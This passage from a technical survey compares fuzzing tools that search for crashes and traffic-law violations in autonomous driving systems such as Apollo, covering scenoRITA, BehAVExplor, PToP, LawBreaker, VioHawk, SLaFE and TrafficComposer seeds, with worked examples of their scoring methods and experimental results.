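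That number is large because scenoRITA uses Sim-Control, a lightweight simulator built into Apollo 7.0. It skips the sensors and the control module, gives the planner the true positions of the NPCs, and moves the ego vehicle exactly as planned. On a map of San Francisco, scenoRITA ran about 408 scenarios an hour, while AV-Fuzzer, which needs LGSVL, ran about 44.

When the search ends, scenoRITA removes duplicate violations by clustering those with similar features. For collisions, the features are the location, the ego vehicle's speed, the side of the impact, and the NPC's type, size and speed. For other violations, they are location, speed, duration and severity. Clustering reduced 5,617 violations to 1,146, and a manual check of 10 of the 30 experiments supported the grouping.

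Each experiment lasted up to 12 hours, with five repeats per tool and map:

| Map | scenoRITA | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 431 unique violations in 60 hours | AV-Fuzzer: 7 in 60 hours |
| Borregas Avenue, one city block | 305 in 60 hours | AutoFuzz: 37 in 5 hours |

AutoFuzz could not run for more than an hour at a time in this set-up. On Borregas Avenue, it found 7.4 unique violations an hour and scenoRITA found 5.1, so the comparison doesn't show that scenoRITA is faster. The shorter runs give AutoFuzz an advantage, though, because new violations get harder to find as the total grows. Of AutoFuzz's 37 violations, 35 were slow lane changes.

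The result against AV-Fuzzer is stronger. Even when counted per scenario, scenoRITA found a new violation about once in 57 runs, compared with once in 379 for AV-Fuzzer. Much of this gap comes from the collision oracle. In one 12-hour experiment, AV-Fuzzer caused 190 crashes in 570 runs, and the oracle rejected all of them because an NPC had hit the ego vehicle from behind (69) or changed lanes recklessly (121).

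Complete freedom also has a drawback, because on a large map NPCs often start far from the ego vehicle and need many generations to come near it. Only 62 of the 1,146 violations are collisions, and the average number of collisions was highest on the smallest map, at 5.4 per experiment. But the freedom also led the ego vehicle to places where it stopped and never moved again. Huai and colleagues traced this to an error in the map, and Apollo's developers accepted their correction.

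### Rewarding new behaviour

scenoRITA counts the same mistake at two junctions as two violations, because place is one of the features it compares. Cheng, Zhou and Xie (2023), in *BehAVExplor*, looked at what the ego vehicle did instead. Their tool turns each run into a string of symbols:

1. It resamples the recorded run at even intervals of 0.1 seconds.
2. It slides a one-second window along the run and computes eight statistics for each quantity, such as the mean, the minimum and the variance of the speed.
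3. It sorts the windows from the whole collection of seeds into ten groups with k-means, an algorithm that puts similar lists of numbers together. Steady driving might form one group and braking another.
4. It writes the run as the sequence of its group numbers.

To compare two runs, BehAVExplor counts the positions at which their strings differ, adds the difference in length, and divides by the longer length. The strings 3 3 3 7 7 1 and 3 3 5 5 7 1 1 1 differ at two positions and their lengths differ by two, so their distance is 4/8 = 0.5. A safe run joins the collection of seeds if its distance from every earlier one exceeds 0.4, or if it came closer to a violation than its parent did.

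This measure is sensitive to timing. If the car in the run 1 1 2 2 3 3 spends two more steps in its opening state, the run becomes 1 1 1 1 2 2 3 3. Four positions differ and the length differs by two, so the distance is 0.75. The same drive with a slightly later start would therefore count as new behaviour. Cheng and colleagues rejected a method that stretches runs to align them, because it would treat crawling behind a slow car as identical to a normal drive.

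A run that contains a violation goes on a separate list and never becomes a parent. A crash therefore cannot have descendants that repeat it, as crashes did in AV-Fuzzer, but the crash's own parent can still produce similar crashes.

An energy value decides how often the fuzzer mutates each seed. Every initial seed starts at 1, and a seed's chance of selection is proportional to its energy. After each child, the energy changes as follows:

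*E* ← *E* + 0.5*F* + 0.5*V* − 0.05

- *F* rewards failures. If the child failed, *F* is the share of the seed's children that have failed so far. If the child was safe, *F* is −0.1 times the share that were safe.
- *V* is the parent's violation score minus the child's, divided by (1 − the distance between their behaviour strings). The violation score adds the smallest distance to another car, the smallest distance to a line the car must not cross, and up to 10 for finishing near the destination. Lower is more dangerous.
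- The 0.05 is a charge for being selected, which stops the fuzzer from using one seed for ever.

Suppose a new seed has a violation score of 12, and its first child is safe, scores 11 and has a behaviour distance of 0.5. Then *F* = −0.1 and *V* = 1/0.5 = 2, and the energy rises to 1.9. If the child had scored 13 instead, *V* would be −2 and the energy would drop to −0.1. The selection rule treats negative energy as zero, so the seed would never be selected again after a single child that was a metre safer.

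The formula penalises scenarios that BehAVExplor admits only for their new behaviour even more. Such a scenario starts with 1 + 0.5*V*, and its behaviour distance from its parent is above 0.4. If its violation score is worse than its parent's by 1.2 or more, it starts at zero or below and never has a child. If the code follows the published formula, the tool never uses some of the varied scenarios it collects.

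Energy also determines how much the fuzzer changes a scenario. If the energy is below 0.5, the fuzzer gives NPCs new routes, and if it is above 0.5, the fuzzer changes only their positions and speeds along their existing routes. *DynNPC* (2024), which gives NPCs driving strategies to follow during the run, later reused this selection method.

### More crashes, fewer kinds of crash

Cheng and colleagues tested Apollo 6.0 in LGSVL, bypassing perception, in four situations: driving straight through a junction without traffic lights, turning left at one, following a lane, and changing lanes. They compared their tool with random mutation, AV-Fuzzer and SAMOTA, a many-objective search that uses surrogate models. Each tool ran for 12 hours per situation, five times. The researchers sorted all violations by hand, according to what the ego vehicle did and why it failed.

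The figures below are averages per 12-hour run over the four situations. Two of the published totals don't equal the sum of their parts, so these figures are based on the parts.

| Tool | Violations | Distinct types |
|---|---|---|
| Random mutation | 31.6 | 5.1 |
| SAMOTA | 23.3 | 3.5 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 39.2 | 5.4 |
| BehAVExplor | 60.9 | 7.2 |
| BehAVExplor without behaviour feedback | 70.4 | 4.5 |
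| BehAVExplor without energy | 52.0 | 6.8 |

Without behaviour feedback, a search guided only by danger finds more than twice as many violations as random mutation but fewer distinct types, and this holds in all four situations. This is the clearest evidence in this group of papers that guiding a search by danger narrows it. Adding behaviour feedback reduces the number of violations by about one in seven and increases the number of types by more than half. The energy rule has less effect on variety and mainly recovers violations that would otherwise be lost by favouring new behaviour.

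Across all repeats, BehAVExplor found 16 types, AV-Fuzzer 12, random mutation 10 and SAMOTA 8. In a test on the straight-through junction, BehAVExplor found 10 types when each symbol described a one-second window of driving and 5 when it described a single instant.

### What Pareto ranking favours

Pareto ranking is well suited to goals with different units. scenoRITA's scores are in metres, km/h, seconds and m/s², and any weighted sum of these would arbitrarily favour some violations over others.

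A Pareto front contains the best trade-offs, which may not be what a tester wants. Suppose the car passes 0.2 m from a cyclist while braking at 9 m/s² in one run, and 1 m from a van while braking at 4.5 m/s² in another. If the goals are closeness and hard braking, the cyclist run dominates the van run, although the van run may expose a different fault. The cyclist run is the better choice for a tester who wants the worst case, but a tester who wants a long list of faults would keep both. AutoFuzz uses a weighted sum because it aims to find many faults.

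Crowding distance adds to the bias. If NSGA-II has room for only two of A, B and C, it keeps the extremes, A and B, and drops C, which is both fairly dangerous and fairly new.

Adding goals makes this worse. If scores are independent and random, the chance that one of two scenarios dominates the other is 1 in 2 with two goals, but only 1 in 16 with five. Most of the population then shares the first front, and selection depends on crowding distance. *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems (2022)* uses the term "many-objective" for algorithms designed for more than three goals. One of these, MOSA, always keeps the best scenario for each goal that no test has yet met. That suits a tester who needs one example of each violation, but it gives the search little reason to look for a second kind of collision.

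SAMOTA extends many-objective algorithms of this kind, and the low number of types it found fits the objection. But it also spent 5.7 of its 12 hours training and running surrogate models, so the result can't be attributed to the ranking. None of these experiments varies only the ranking method. Pareto ranking seems to be a good way to handle the problem of weights but not, by itself, the problem of copies.

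### Particles that repel one another

Liang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *From Particles to Perils*, dropped the genetic algorithm. Their tool, PToP, chooses where 20 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians start, and a separate program steers them during the run. Each test has four steps:

1. PToP draws random candidate scenarios and picks the one whose nearest already-executed scenario is farthest away. AV-Fuzzer's restart has a similar aim, but PToP does this for every test.
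2. A small neural network, the hazard model, estimates from the starting positions how dangerous each NPC will be. The five most dangerous become particles.
3. The particles move towards greater danger while pushing one another apart.
4. The scenario runs, and the network learns from how close each NPC came, how fast the gap closed and how the two were heading.

Step 3 uses Stein variational gradient descent, a method from statistics for spreading a set of points over the likely regions of a distribution. Each particle *x* consists of an NPC's distance ahead of the ego vehicle, its distance to the side and its relative heading. Particle *i* moves in the direction

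φ(*x<sub>i</sub>*) = (1/*N*) Σ<sub>*j*</sub> [ *k*(*x<sub>j</sub>*, *x<sub>i</sub>*) τ∇*h*(*x<sub>j</sub>*) + β∇<sub>*x<sub>j</sub>*</sub>*k*(*x<sub>j</sub>*, *x<sub>i</sub>*) ]

Here *N* is the number of particles, *h* is the hazard estimate, and *k* is a closeness score that falls from 1 towards 0 as two particles move apart. The term with τ moves a particle uphill on the hazard estimate, using the slopes at its neighbours' positions as well as at its own. The term with β pushes it away from its neighbours. The constants τ and β set the strength of these two effects.

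The push in one dimension is 2 × distance × *k*, where *k* = exp(−distance²). It is 0.20 at a distance of 0.1, 0.74 at 1, and almost zero at 3. Two particles in the same spot don't push each other, so PToP has an extra rule that keeps them at least a lane's width apart.

The particles are road users within one scenario, so their repulsion spreads traffic around the ego vehicle. It does not push whole scenarios apart; the farthest-candidate rule in step 1 does that. The experiments bear this out. Liang and colleagues tested Apollo 8.0 on four CARLA maps, with 400 runs per configuration and four repeats. All the versions below appear to use the same program to steer NPCs during the run, and the figures are averages over the maps:

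| Source of the starting positions | Runs with a violation | Average distance between violating scenarios (0 to 1) | Share of map starting points used near violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 19.9% | 0.29 | 43% |
| Genetic algorithm (NSGA-II) | 20.2% | 0.29 | 39% |
| Random, then particles | 19.7% | 0.30 | 46% |
| Farthest candidate, then particles (PToP) | 22.8% | 0.32 | 49% |

Particles alone cover somewhat more of the map than random starts but cause no more violations. Combining them with the farthest-candidate rule, as PToP does, gives a modest gain, with about 91 violations in 400 runs instead of about 80. The reported improvement of "up to 27.68%" is relative and amounts to five percentage points on one map.

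PToP also beat a reimplementation of MOSAT, by 22.8% to 19.1%. This is weak evidence about the original MOSAT, because the reimplementation's danger score records only whether a violation occurred, so NSGA-II could rank safe runs only by variety. Its mutation also redraws the scenario instead of adjusting it. These choices make the genetic algorithm close to random search, and the two performed similarly in the table.

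### Variety of inputs, behaviour and causes

Each tool measures variety differently, so "more diverse" means different things in different papers. PToP uses a distance and AutoFuzz uses thresholds to compare inputs, such as the NPCs' starting positions, colours and speeds. BehAVExplor uses strings to compare what the ego vehicle did. Its 16 hand-sorted types also reflect why the vehicle failed.

Different scenarios can fail for the same reason. One type of collision BehAVExplor found happened because Apollo 6.0 treated slow-moving cars as stationary and didn't predict their movement. AV-Fuzzer had already found what looks like the same weakness in Apollo 3.5. A fuzzer could keep changing the slow car's colour, type and position and count each crash as new.

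Similar behaviour can also have different causes. BehAVExplor's list includes crashes in which Apollo doesn't slow down for cars in the lane it is moving into, and others in which it detects a car there but doesn't abandon the lane change in time. Both are lane-change collisions, but the fixes would probably differ.

A developer wants to count the causes of failures, but a person usually has to work these out after the run, too late to guide the search. Behaviour is available as soon as the run ends, and BehAVExplor's ablation suggests it is a useful substitute, since rewarding new behaviour raised the number of failure types, sorted by hand, from 4.5 to 7.2. The sorting still depends on judgement, and another team might merge the two lane-change faults and count 15 types instead of 16.

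## LawBreaker, VioHawk and SLaFE, searching for breaches of traffic law

Traffic laws define ways of driving badly, so a fuzzer based on them can target known kinds of failure. DriveFuzz uses a few traffic rules, but only as oracles. LawBreaker, VioHawk and SLaFE use each rule as both the oracle and the fitness function.

### A rule that returns a number

Signal temporal logic (STL) is a notation for rules about quantities that change over time, such as a car's speed. A formula combines comparisons ("speed is at most 50") using "and", "or", "not" and words about time, mainly "always" and "eventually". Ordinarily, a run either satisfies the formula or doesn't, so the result can't be used to rank safe runs. According to *Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis* (2020), Fainekos and Pappas introduced a numerical interpretation in 2006,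 which gives each run a number called its robustness. Robustness is positive if the run kept the rule and negative if it broke it, and its size is the margin by which the run did so.

| Formula | Robustness |
|---|---|
| speed is at most 50 | 50 − speed |
| not A | the robustness of A with its sign reversed |
| A and B | the smaller of the two |
| A or B | the larger of the two |
| always A | the smallest value of A during the run |
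| eventually A | the largest value of A during the run |

Under the rule "speed is always at most 50 km/h", a run in which the simulator logs 42, 47 and 49 km/h has margins of 8, 3 and 1. The "always" operator takes the smallest margin, so the run scores 1. A mutant with a top speed of 53 km/h scores −3 and breaks the rule. A run with a top speed of 30 km/h scores 20, which makes it a worse parent for mutation than the first run.

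Most traffic rules have the form "if A, then B", which is the same as "not A, or B". In *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019) describe a weakness of this form that they call the scale problem. Their example is a rule that the car must be going faster than 20 km/h whenever the engine is above 4,000 revolutions per minute. The score at each moment is the larger of 4,000 − revolutions and speed − 20. At 3,000 revolutions the first number is 1,000, and the second can't come near that, so changes in speed don't affect the score. Counting revolutions per hour would make the mismatch 60 times worse. To avoid combining the two numbers, their search works on one part of the rule at a time and favours the part on which it has made more progress relative to that part's own scale.

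### LawBreaker and the ways to break a rule

LawBreaker (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2022) was the first fuzzer built to test an ADS against a national traffic code. Its rule language is based on STL and has variables that describe the road as the driver sees it, such as the colour of the light ahead, whether a stop line lies within a given distance, and whether a vehicle with priority is in the way. A rule in this language works on any map. An older language that the paper compares it with requires the tester to name each traffic light by its identifier and rewrite the rule for every scenario.

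Their main example is Article 38 of China's road traffic regulations, on traffic lights. The part about yellow lights says only that vehicles that have crossed the stop line can continue. Sun and colleagues turned it into two conditions that must always hold:

- If the light is yellow and the car is on the stop line, its speed must rise above 0.5 km/h within two time steps.
- If the light is yellow and the car is up to 3.5 m before the line, its speed must fall below 0.5 km/h within three time steps.

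In one run, Apollo reached the stop line as the light turned yellow, hesitated, and then crossed on red. In another, it rushed through when it could have stopped, and caused an accident. These faults need different repairs, so LawBreaker looks for each separately.

To do so, it derives from each formula a list of the ways to break it. A rule that requires both A and B is broken if either fails, so the list includes the ways to break each. A rule that requires only one of A or B is broken only if both fail. "Always A" is broken if A is false at some moment, and "eventually A" is broken if A is false throughout. For example, suppose a rule limits speed to 30 km/h in heavy rain or heavy fog. Its list has two entries, speeding in heavy rain and speeding in heavy fog, and a fuzzer that has found only the first must still search for the second.

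LawBreaker then computes the robustness of each entry instead of the robustness of the rule. This reverses the sign, so the search looks for high scores, and a score of zero or more means a violation. In the 50 km/h example, the lawful run would score −1 and the mutant 3. The search proceeds as follows:

1. It runs 20 random scenarios and scores each against every entry on the list.
2. If a scenario scores zero or more on an entry, LawBreaker saves the scenario and crosses the entry off.
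3. For each remaining entry, it remembers the scenario that came closest.
4. It breeds the next 20 scenarios from those it remembered, choosing parents by tournament with a bias towards high scores, and repeats.

Robustness therefore guides mutation only through the choice of parents. The mutations randomly adjust positions, speeds, the time of day, the weather, and the types of vehicles and pedestrians. LawBreaker drops an entry after one success, so it never looks for a second example.

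The scale problem also affects LawBreaker, which measures rain from 0 to 1 and speed in km/h. Suppose heavy rain starts at 0.5. A dry run at 31 km/h misses the rain threshold by 0.5 and scores −0.5, while a run in heavy rain at 25 km/h misses the speed threshold by 5 and scores −5. The dry run ranks higher only because of the units. This does little harm here, since the fuzzer can change the rain directly but not the ego vehicle's speed. For other rules, it could direct the search toward the wrong condition.

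Sun and colleagues considered 60 rules relevant. They could write down 57 of them but test only 24, mostly because the simulator lacked things like railway crossings and arrow-shaped traffic lights. Apollo 6.0 broke 14 of the 24, and Apollo 5.0 broke 12 of those 14. An accident also occurred in 173 of the test cases. Others involved no danger, as when the ego vehicle stood still at a green light or drove in circles because it never made a lane change needed to reach its destination.

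The 24 rules can be broken in 82 ways. Sun and colleagues compared LawBreaker with random generation in three road situations, with 420 runs per trial and four trials for each version of Apollo. On average, LawBreaker covered 23 of the 82 ways and random generation covered 20. Most of the rules cannot be broken at a T-junction, which limits what any search can find there. But the small difference suggests that most of LawBreaker's value comes from its detailed oracle rather than its search.

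Two later tools kept the rules and replaced the genetic algorithm. *Testing Automated Driving Systems by Breaking Many Laws Efficiently* (2023) presents ABLE, which trains a generative network to propose scenarios in proportion to how promising they are. ABLE found violations of 17% more laws than the previous best method on Apollo 6.0 and 25% more on Apollo 7.0. *ROMAN* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a Transformer and weights each rule by its severity times how often drivers break it. A language model scores both from 0 to 4. ROMAN found violations of all 81 clauses in its rule set, while at two-way junctions ABLE missed 3 and LawBreaker missed 8. Multiplying the two scores oddly gives a fatal but rare offence (4 × 0.5) a lower weight than a minor but common one (1 × 3).

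### VioHawk and the map of forbidden places

A robustness score helps a fuzzer choose which scenario to change, but not what to change in it. *VioHawk* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2024) guides that second choice by mapping each traffic rule to hazardous areas of the road, where the ego vehicle would break the rule by being there at a given moment. When the light is red, for example, the hazardous area is the strip just beyond the stop line, and it disappears when the light turns green.

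VioHawk defines each hazardous area by combining three kinds of ready-made pieces. A driving intention, such as crossing a junction, selects the relevant roads within 50 m of the ego vehicle's starting position. A restricted area marks a place on those roads, such as a crosswalk. One or more conditions specify when that place becomes hazardous, for example when a pedestrian is on it. The oracle reports a violation if any part of the ego vehicle touches a hazardous area. A person still has to choose the pieces for each new rule.

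For the fitness, VioHawk examines the run at four-second intervals. It estimates the drivable area, which is everywhere the car could physically go next without hitting anything, and computes

score = hazardous part of the drivable area ÷ whole drivable area

Each run is scored by its highest value. Suppose the ego vehicle can reach 120 m² of road and 30 m² of that is hazardous, which gives a value of 0.25. If another car then blocks 60 m² of the safe part, the value rises to 0.5, although the hazardous area hasn't changed.

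This is also how VioHawk mutates scenarios. It takes the moment with the highest score, divides the surroundings of the ego vehicle into eight zones, and finds the zone with the most safe drivable space. Then it fills that zone by adding a car, slowing one down or shifting its starting position. It chooses the zone deterministically, but the size of each change is partly random. A new car can't appear halfway through a run, so VioHawk places it at the start and relies on it to hold its position relative to the ego vehicle until the critical moment. This mostly works, though 75 of the 426 changes that VioHawk made at the start of a run lowered the score.

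In one violation found this way, Apollo 7.0 overtook across double yellow lines. The code that decides whether a lane change is legal checked for single solid lines but not double ones.

To compare tools, Li, Dai and colleagues collected 42 scenarios in which Apollo 7.0 breaks one of ten Chinese or American rules. They recreated these from the videos and reports of earlier studies, then varied the road layout. Each tool started from a simple scene with the right road and minimal traffic, and had three hours to produce the violation. All the tools used VioHawk's oracles but kept their own search methods.

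| Tool | Violations reproduced (of 42) |
|---|---|
| VioHawk | 40 |
| ABLE | 13 |
| LawBreaker | 9 |
| SAMOTA | 6 |
| AutoFuzz | 3 |
| DriveFuzz | 0 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 0 |

VioHawk reproduced 3.1 to 13.3 times as many violations as the tools that reproduced any. On violations that another tool also reproduced, it was 1.6 to 8.9 times as fast. But 16 of the 42 scenarios concern stopping in a forbidden place, which the other tools were not designed to look for and never reproduced. The fairest test of the search is the ten scenarios about red and yellow lights, because LawBreaker and ABLE both have formulas for them. ABLE reproduced all ten in an average of 32 minutes, and VioHawk in 11. The mutations therefore seem to speed up the search about threefold, and the rest of the gap comes from VioHawk having rules that the other tools lack.

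In tests of ten further rules, VioHawk found that Apollo 7.0 broke nine, and that Apollo 8.0 also broke eight of those. VioHawk doesn't cover rules about lights and indicators, although LawBreaker had found Apollo breaking several of them.

### SLaFE and cooperative co-evolution

SLaFE automates the translation and searches for all the violations together. In *LLM-Based Semantic Modeling and Cooperative Evolutionary Fuzzing for Traffic Violation Scenario Generation*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it on the same ten rules.

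The translation uses GPT-4o-mini, a small language model, in two stages. The model first describes the moment of a violation: which road users are present, what each is doing, and what the ego vehicle does wrong. Then, using one prompt per field and a list of allowed values, it fills in five fields: the ego vehicle's intention, the place, the states of the road users, the position relative to some reference point, and the map features that must exist. SLaFE builds seed scenarios from these fields, without manually prepared scenes. For the rule about pedestrians on a crosswalk, it would choose a route over a crosswalk and put a walking pedestrian on it.

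Searching for one violation at a time wastes runs, because many rules share the same piece of road. Driving past a stop line on yellow and driving past it on red are different offences in the same place. SLaFE therefore uses cooperative co-evolution, in which several populations evolve side by side and help one another. In the textbook version, each population evolves one component of a solution. In SLaFE, each population belongs to one rule and holds complete scenarios, and the help consists of passing scenarios on:

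1. SLaFE groups rules whose seed scenarios have similar features, such as the four rules about stopping in forbidden places.
2. It gives each rule its own population.
3. The rules take turns. On its turn, a rule takes one scenario from its population, mutates it and runs it. The mutation fills safe space as VioHawk does, and also changes the speed of cars that block the way into the hazardous area.
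4. If the run breaks the rule, SLaFE saves the scenario.
5. The scenario joins the rule's own population. If the population is full, it has to beat a scenario already there, using VioHawk's score.
6. SLaFE also scores the same run against every other rule in the group. If the run does well there, the scenario is copied into that rule's population, along with the mutation that produced it.
7. The next rule takes its turn, and the cycle continues until the budget runs out.

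Suppose a run meant to provoke a red-light violation scores only 0.2 for that rule but 0.5 for the rule against passing a vehicle that has stopped at a crosswalk. If the weakest scenario in the second population scores 0.3, the new one replaces it. One simulation has then served two searches, and the only extra cost is a second calculation on the recorded run. (The published pseudocode puts the copy back into the first population, but the text makes the intention clear.)

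Liu and colleagues gave each tool three hours. On Apollo 7.0, SLaFE triggered violations of all ten rules, VioHawk triggered violations of nine, and the other tools triggered violations of three at most. SLaFE took 5.1 minutes per rule on average, and VioHawk took 9.0.

The difference between ten and nine is the rule about vehicles stopped at a crosswalk, which VioHawk did not break here. VioHawk's developers reported breaking it within 12 minutes in all five road layouts they tried, on the same versions of Apollo and the simulator, so the failure here may be due to the starting scenes. SLaFE works on all the rules at once, and Liu and colleagues count each rule's time from the moment the previous rule was broken. SLaFE's average time is still meaningful, because the ten intervals add up to the whole search, about 51 minutes. The times for individual rules are not comparable, because they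 leave out earlier runs that contributed to the result. For example, SLaFE's 80 seconds for stopping near a traffic light exclude all the runs before the previous rule was broken.

The better evidence for co-evolution is a test without sharing, in which SLaFE triggered nine of the ten violations, missing the same stopped-vehicle rule, and needed 11.7 simulations per rule instead of 5.5. With sharing, that rule's population received scenarios that had evolved for traffic-light rules and already contained the necessary traffic. Liu and colleagues mention no repeated trials, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

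### What law-based oracles get wrong

Some laws are too vague to write as a formula. Sun and colleagues gave up on one that tells drivers to obey ferry staff. More often, a vague law can be written as a formula if the tester supplies the missing numbers, which determine what counts as a violation. At 50 km/h a car needs about 16 m to stop, even when braking at 6 m/s². If the light turns yellow when the car is 3 m from the line, LawBreaker's formula still requires it to come almost to a standstill, which would leave it in the junction.

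Permissions are harder still, because STL has no operator for "may". Article 38 says that vehicles turning right *can* pass a red light if they don't hinder anyone. In LawBreaker's formula, a car in that position *must* start moving within two time steps, and Chi and colleagues use nearly the same rule in ROMAN. A driver who lawfully waits for green would break the formula. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) points to deontic logic, the logic of obligations and permissions, for expressing rules with justified exceptions, but a fuzzer would still need a graded score from it.

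VioHawk's areas leave out legal exceptions in another way. Its rule against parking within 30 feet (9 m) of a traffic light flags an ego vehicle whose speed stays at zero for some time in that area. Taken literally, the rule also flags a car waiting at a red light. Li, Dai and colleagues checked their benchmark results by hand and found no false alarms. SLaFE avoids the problem by keeping the lights green in parking scenarios. Testers applying the rule to ordinary traffic would need to add an exception for red lights.

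VioHawk's fitness score has a related flaw. It reaches its maximum of 1 when everywhere the car can go is hazardous, and no ADS could obey the law there. The search favours such scenes, so a tester should check that the car had a lawful way out, just as they should check who was at fault in a collision.

Language models also introduce errors. When a law doesn't state what the other road users are doing, SLaFE's model sometimes adds irrelevant ones or gives them the wrong state. SLaFE's second stage, which asks for one field at a time, filled in the fields correctly for all ten rules, judged against answers that two researchers had agreed on. A single prompt that went straight from the law to the fields was right for seven. Using two stages but asking for all the fields at once was right for only three, so the improvement comes from asking for one field at a time. The ten rules were short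 paraphrases, though, which are easier to translate than a statute.

Tests on harder texts gave worse results. Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, had GPT-4.1 translate 20 rules that German courts had derived from a single road marking, the solid white line. Their best prompt got 75% right, and simpler ones got 55 to 60%. An earlier tool reached 73% with GPT-4, according to *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025). Deciding where a law applies is also difficult. Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, asked a small open model to match Chinese provisions to types of road scene. It found 96% of the correct matches, but only 19% of the matches it proposed were correct. It often labelled provisions that merely mentioned traffic lights as rules about junctions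 or crosswalks. Training on labelled provisions raised the share of proposed matches that were correct from 19% to 76%.

These models are all small or older, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably make fewer mistakes. But a translation error matters more in a fuzzer than in most other uses, because the same translation supplies both the fitness function and the oracle. If the translation is wrong, the search moves toward lawful driving that breaks the mistranslated rule, and the oracle then reports that driving as a violation.

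Finally, an ADS can break a rule that nobody built it to follow. Li, Dai and colleagues read Apollo's code and found that it handles basic rules, such as those about traffic lights, while most others are missing or scattered across files. Apollo is also a Chinese system, but seven of the ten rules in the VioHawk and SLaFE experiments are American. A developer can learn from a breach of an American parking rule that a feature is missing, which is useful before a launch in the United States, but a search is an inefficient way to find this out. Li, Dai and colleagues recommend putting traffic law in a separate module that developers could swap for each country.

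Some of the missing rules matter where Apollo already drives. VioHawk found both Apollo 7.0 and 8.0 stopping inside junctions, and Jian and colleagues list a case in which a robotaxi from Baidu's Apollo Go service did the same on a real road and caused long queues. The causes may differ, since the robotaxi does not necessarily run the open-source version of Apollo.

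## Where seed scenarios come from and how much they matter

SLaFE builds its seed scenarios from the text of each law, whereas LawBreaker starts from scenes that people prepared by hand. This difference could matter a great deal, because a fuzzer with a few hundred runs stays close to its seeds. Zhong and colleagues (2021) thought that a fuzzer's success depends heavily on its initial seeds and its mutation strategy. Tu, Niu and colleagues (2025) measured the contribution of the seeds in *Multi-modal Traffic Scenario Generation for Autonomous Driving System Testing* by replacing the scenes that two fuzzers started from, without changing the fuzzers themselves.

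### A scene from a description and a photograph

Their own seeds come from a tool called TrafficComposer, which takes a short description of a traffic scene and a picture of it. A tester might write that it is cloudy, that an orange car is ahead and that there are other cars in the lanes on both sides. This doesn't settle how many cars there are or where they stand. A photograph does, but it can't show how fast anyone is going or what they will do next. TrafficComposer combines the two:

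1. A language model, GPT-4o, turns the description into a structured record of the weather, the road, the traffic signals and each road user's type, speed and behaviour.
2. Two vision models examine the picture. One finds vehicles, pedestrians and signals, the other finds the lane markings, and together they place each road user in a lane.
3. The tool merges the two records and treats road users in the same place as one. If the records conflict, it trusts the text on weather, signals, speed and behaviour, and the picture on positions and the number of lanes.
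4. It looks for a matching stretch of road on the simulator's map and writes the script. If nobody specified a road user's speed, it picks one at random between 0 and 30 mph (48 km/h).

The TrafficComposer team made 120 scenes from dashboard footage and driving videos, and wrote the descriptions themselves. The scenes come from nine cities in seven countries and contain 7.8 road users on average. TrafficComposer reproduced 97.0% of the details correctly. GPT-4o alone, given the same text and picture, reproduced 89.7% and missed at least one road user in 41 scenes.

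### Two fuzzers, three sets of seeds

DriveFuzz tested five ADSs in CARLA: Autoware, Behavior Agent and three research systems called MMFN, TransFuser and Roach. LawBreaker tested Apollo 6.0 in LGSVL. Each fuzzer ran for six hours with each set of seeds, and the team repeated every experiment ten times. DriveFuzz had 40 seeds per run and LawBreaker had 10, from one of these sources:

- The fuzzer's original seeds. DriveFuzz's are random routes in sunny weather with almost no traffic, and LawBreaker's are ten handmade scenes with about seven other road users each.
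- Scenes from TARGET, an earlier tool that uses a language model to turn traffic rules into scenarios. These came from the Texas Driver Handbook and have one other road user each.
- A random sample of the 120 TrafficComposer scenes.

The table gives the average number of violations in six hours, with the average time to the first one in brackets.

| ADS | Original seeds | TARGET seeds | TrafficComposer seeds |
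|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo (LawBreaker) | 22.1 (32 min) | 21.8 (28 min) | 39.1 (13 min) |
| Autoware | 19.2 (21 min) | 20.9 (22 min) | 41.6 (15 min) |
| MMFN | 22.6 (25 min) | 25.2 (19 min) | 43.8 (13 min) |
| TransFuser | 20.9 (23 min) | 20.1 (21 min) | 45.1 (10 min) |
| Roach | 23.7 (18 min) | 28.3 (19 min) | 48.3 (10 min) |
| Behavior Agent | 36.0 (13 min) | 41.6 (10 min) | 55.2 (6 min) |

The TrafficComposer seeds led to 53% to 117% more violations than the original seeds, and the difference is statistically significant for all six systems. Finding the first violation sooner explains very little of this difference. On Autoware, the first violation came six minutes sooner, but the original seeds produced only about one violation every 19 minutes, so the head start accounts for less than one of the 22 extra violations.

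The number of road users is the obvious explanation for DriveFuzz, which adds one object to a scene per cycle and would need seven or eight cycles to match a typical TrafficComposer seed. It can't explain the Apollo results, because LawBreaker's own seeds were about as crowded as TrafficComposer's and did no better than TARGET's, which had only one other road user. Something about the arrangement or variety of the scenes must matter there.

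Tu and colleagues attribute the gain to accuracy. In a second experiment, TARGET and TrafficComposer both worked from the team's own scenes. TARGET got only 74.3% of the details right, and its seeds again led to far fewer violations than TrafficComposer's. But TARGET can't use pictures, and the written descriptions focus on the two or three most relevant road users. Its scenes are therefore less accurate mainly because they contain fewer road users, so the experiment can't separate the effect of accuracy from the effect of the number of road users.

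### Why seeds are run first

Before fuzzing, the team ran each sampled seed once, unchanged, with the ADS under test. If the ADS crashed or broke a rule, they replaced the seed. DriveFuzz had introduced the same check.

Unless the seeds are first run without mutation, the violation count would include failures that were already in the seeds. When all 120 TrafficComposer scenes were run this way, 37 made at least one of the six ADSs fail. Behavior Agent failed in 27 and Apollo in 7. A random sample of 40 scenes would contain about nine that Behavior Agent fails without mutation, and nine extra violations would be almost half the difference between its violation counts with the original seeds and with the TrafficComposer seeds.

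Seeds that fail the check are still useful test cases. Tu and colleagues reviewed the failures by hand and attributed every one to the ADS, so a tester should leave these scenes out of the search but still report them. A single run is a weak check because CARLA's results vary between runs, and a seed may pass by chance.

### What each source makes likely

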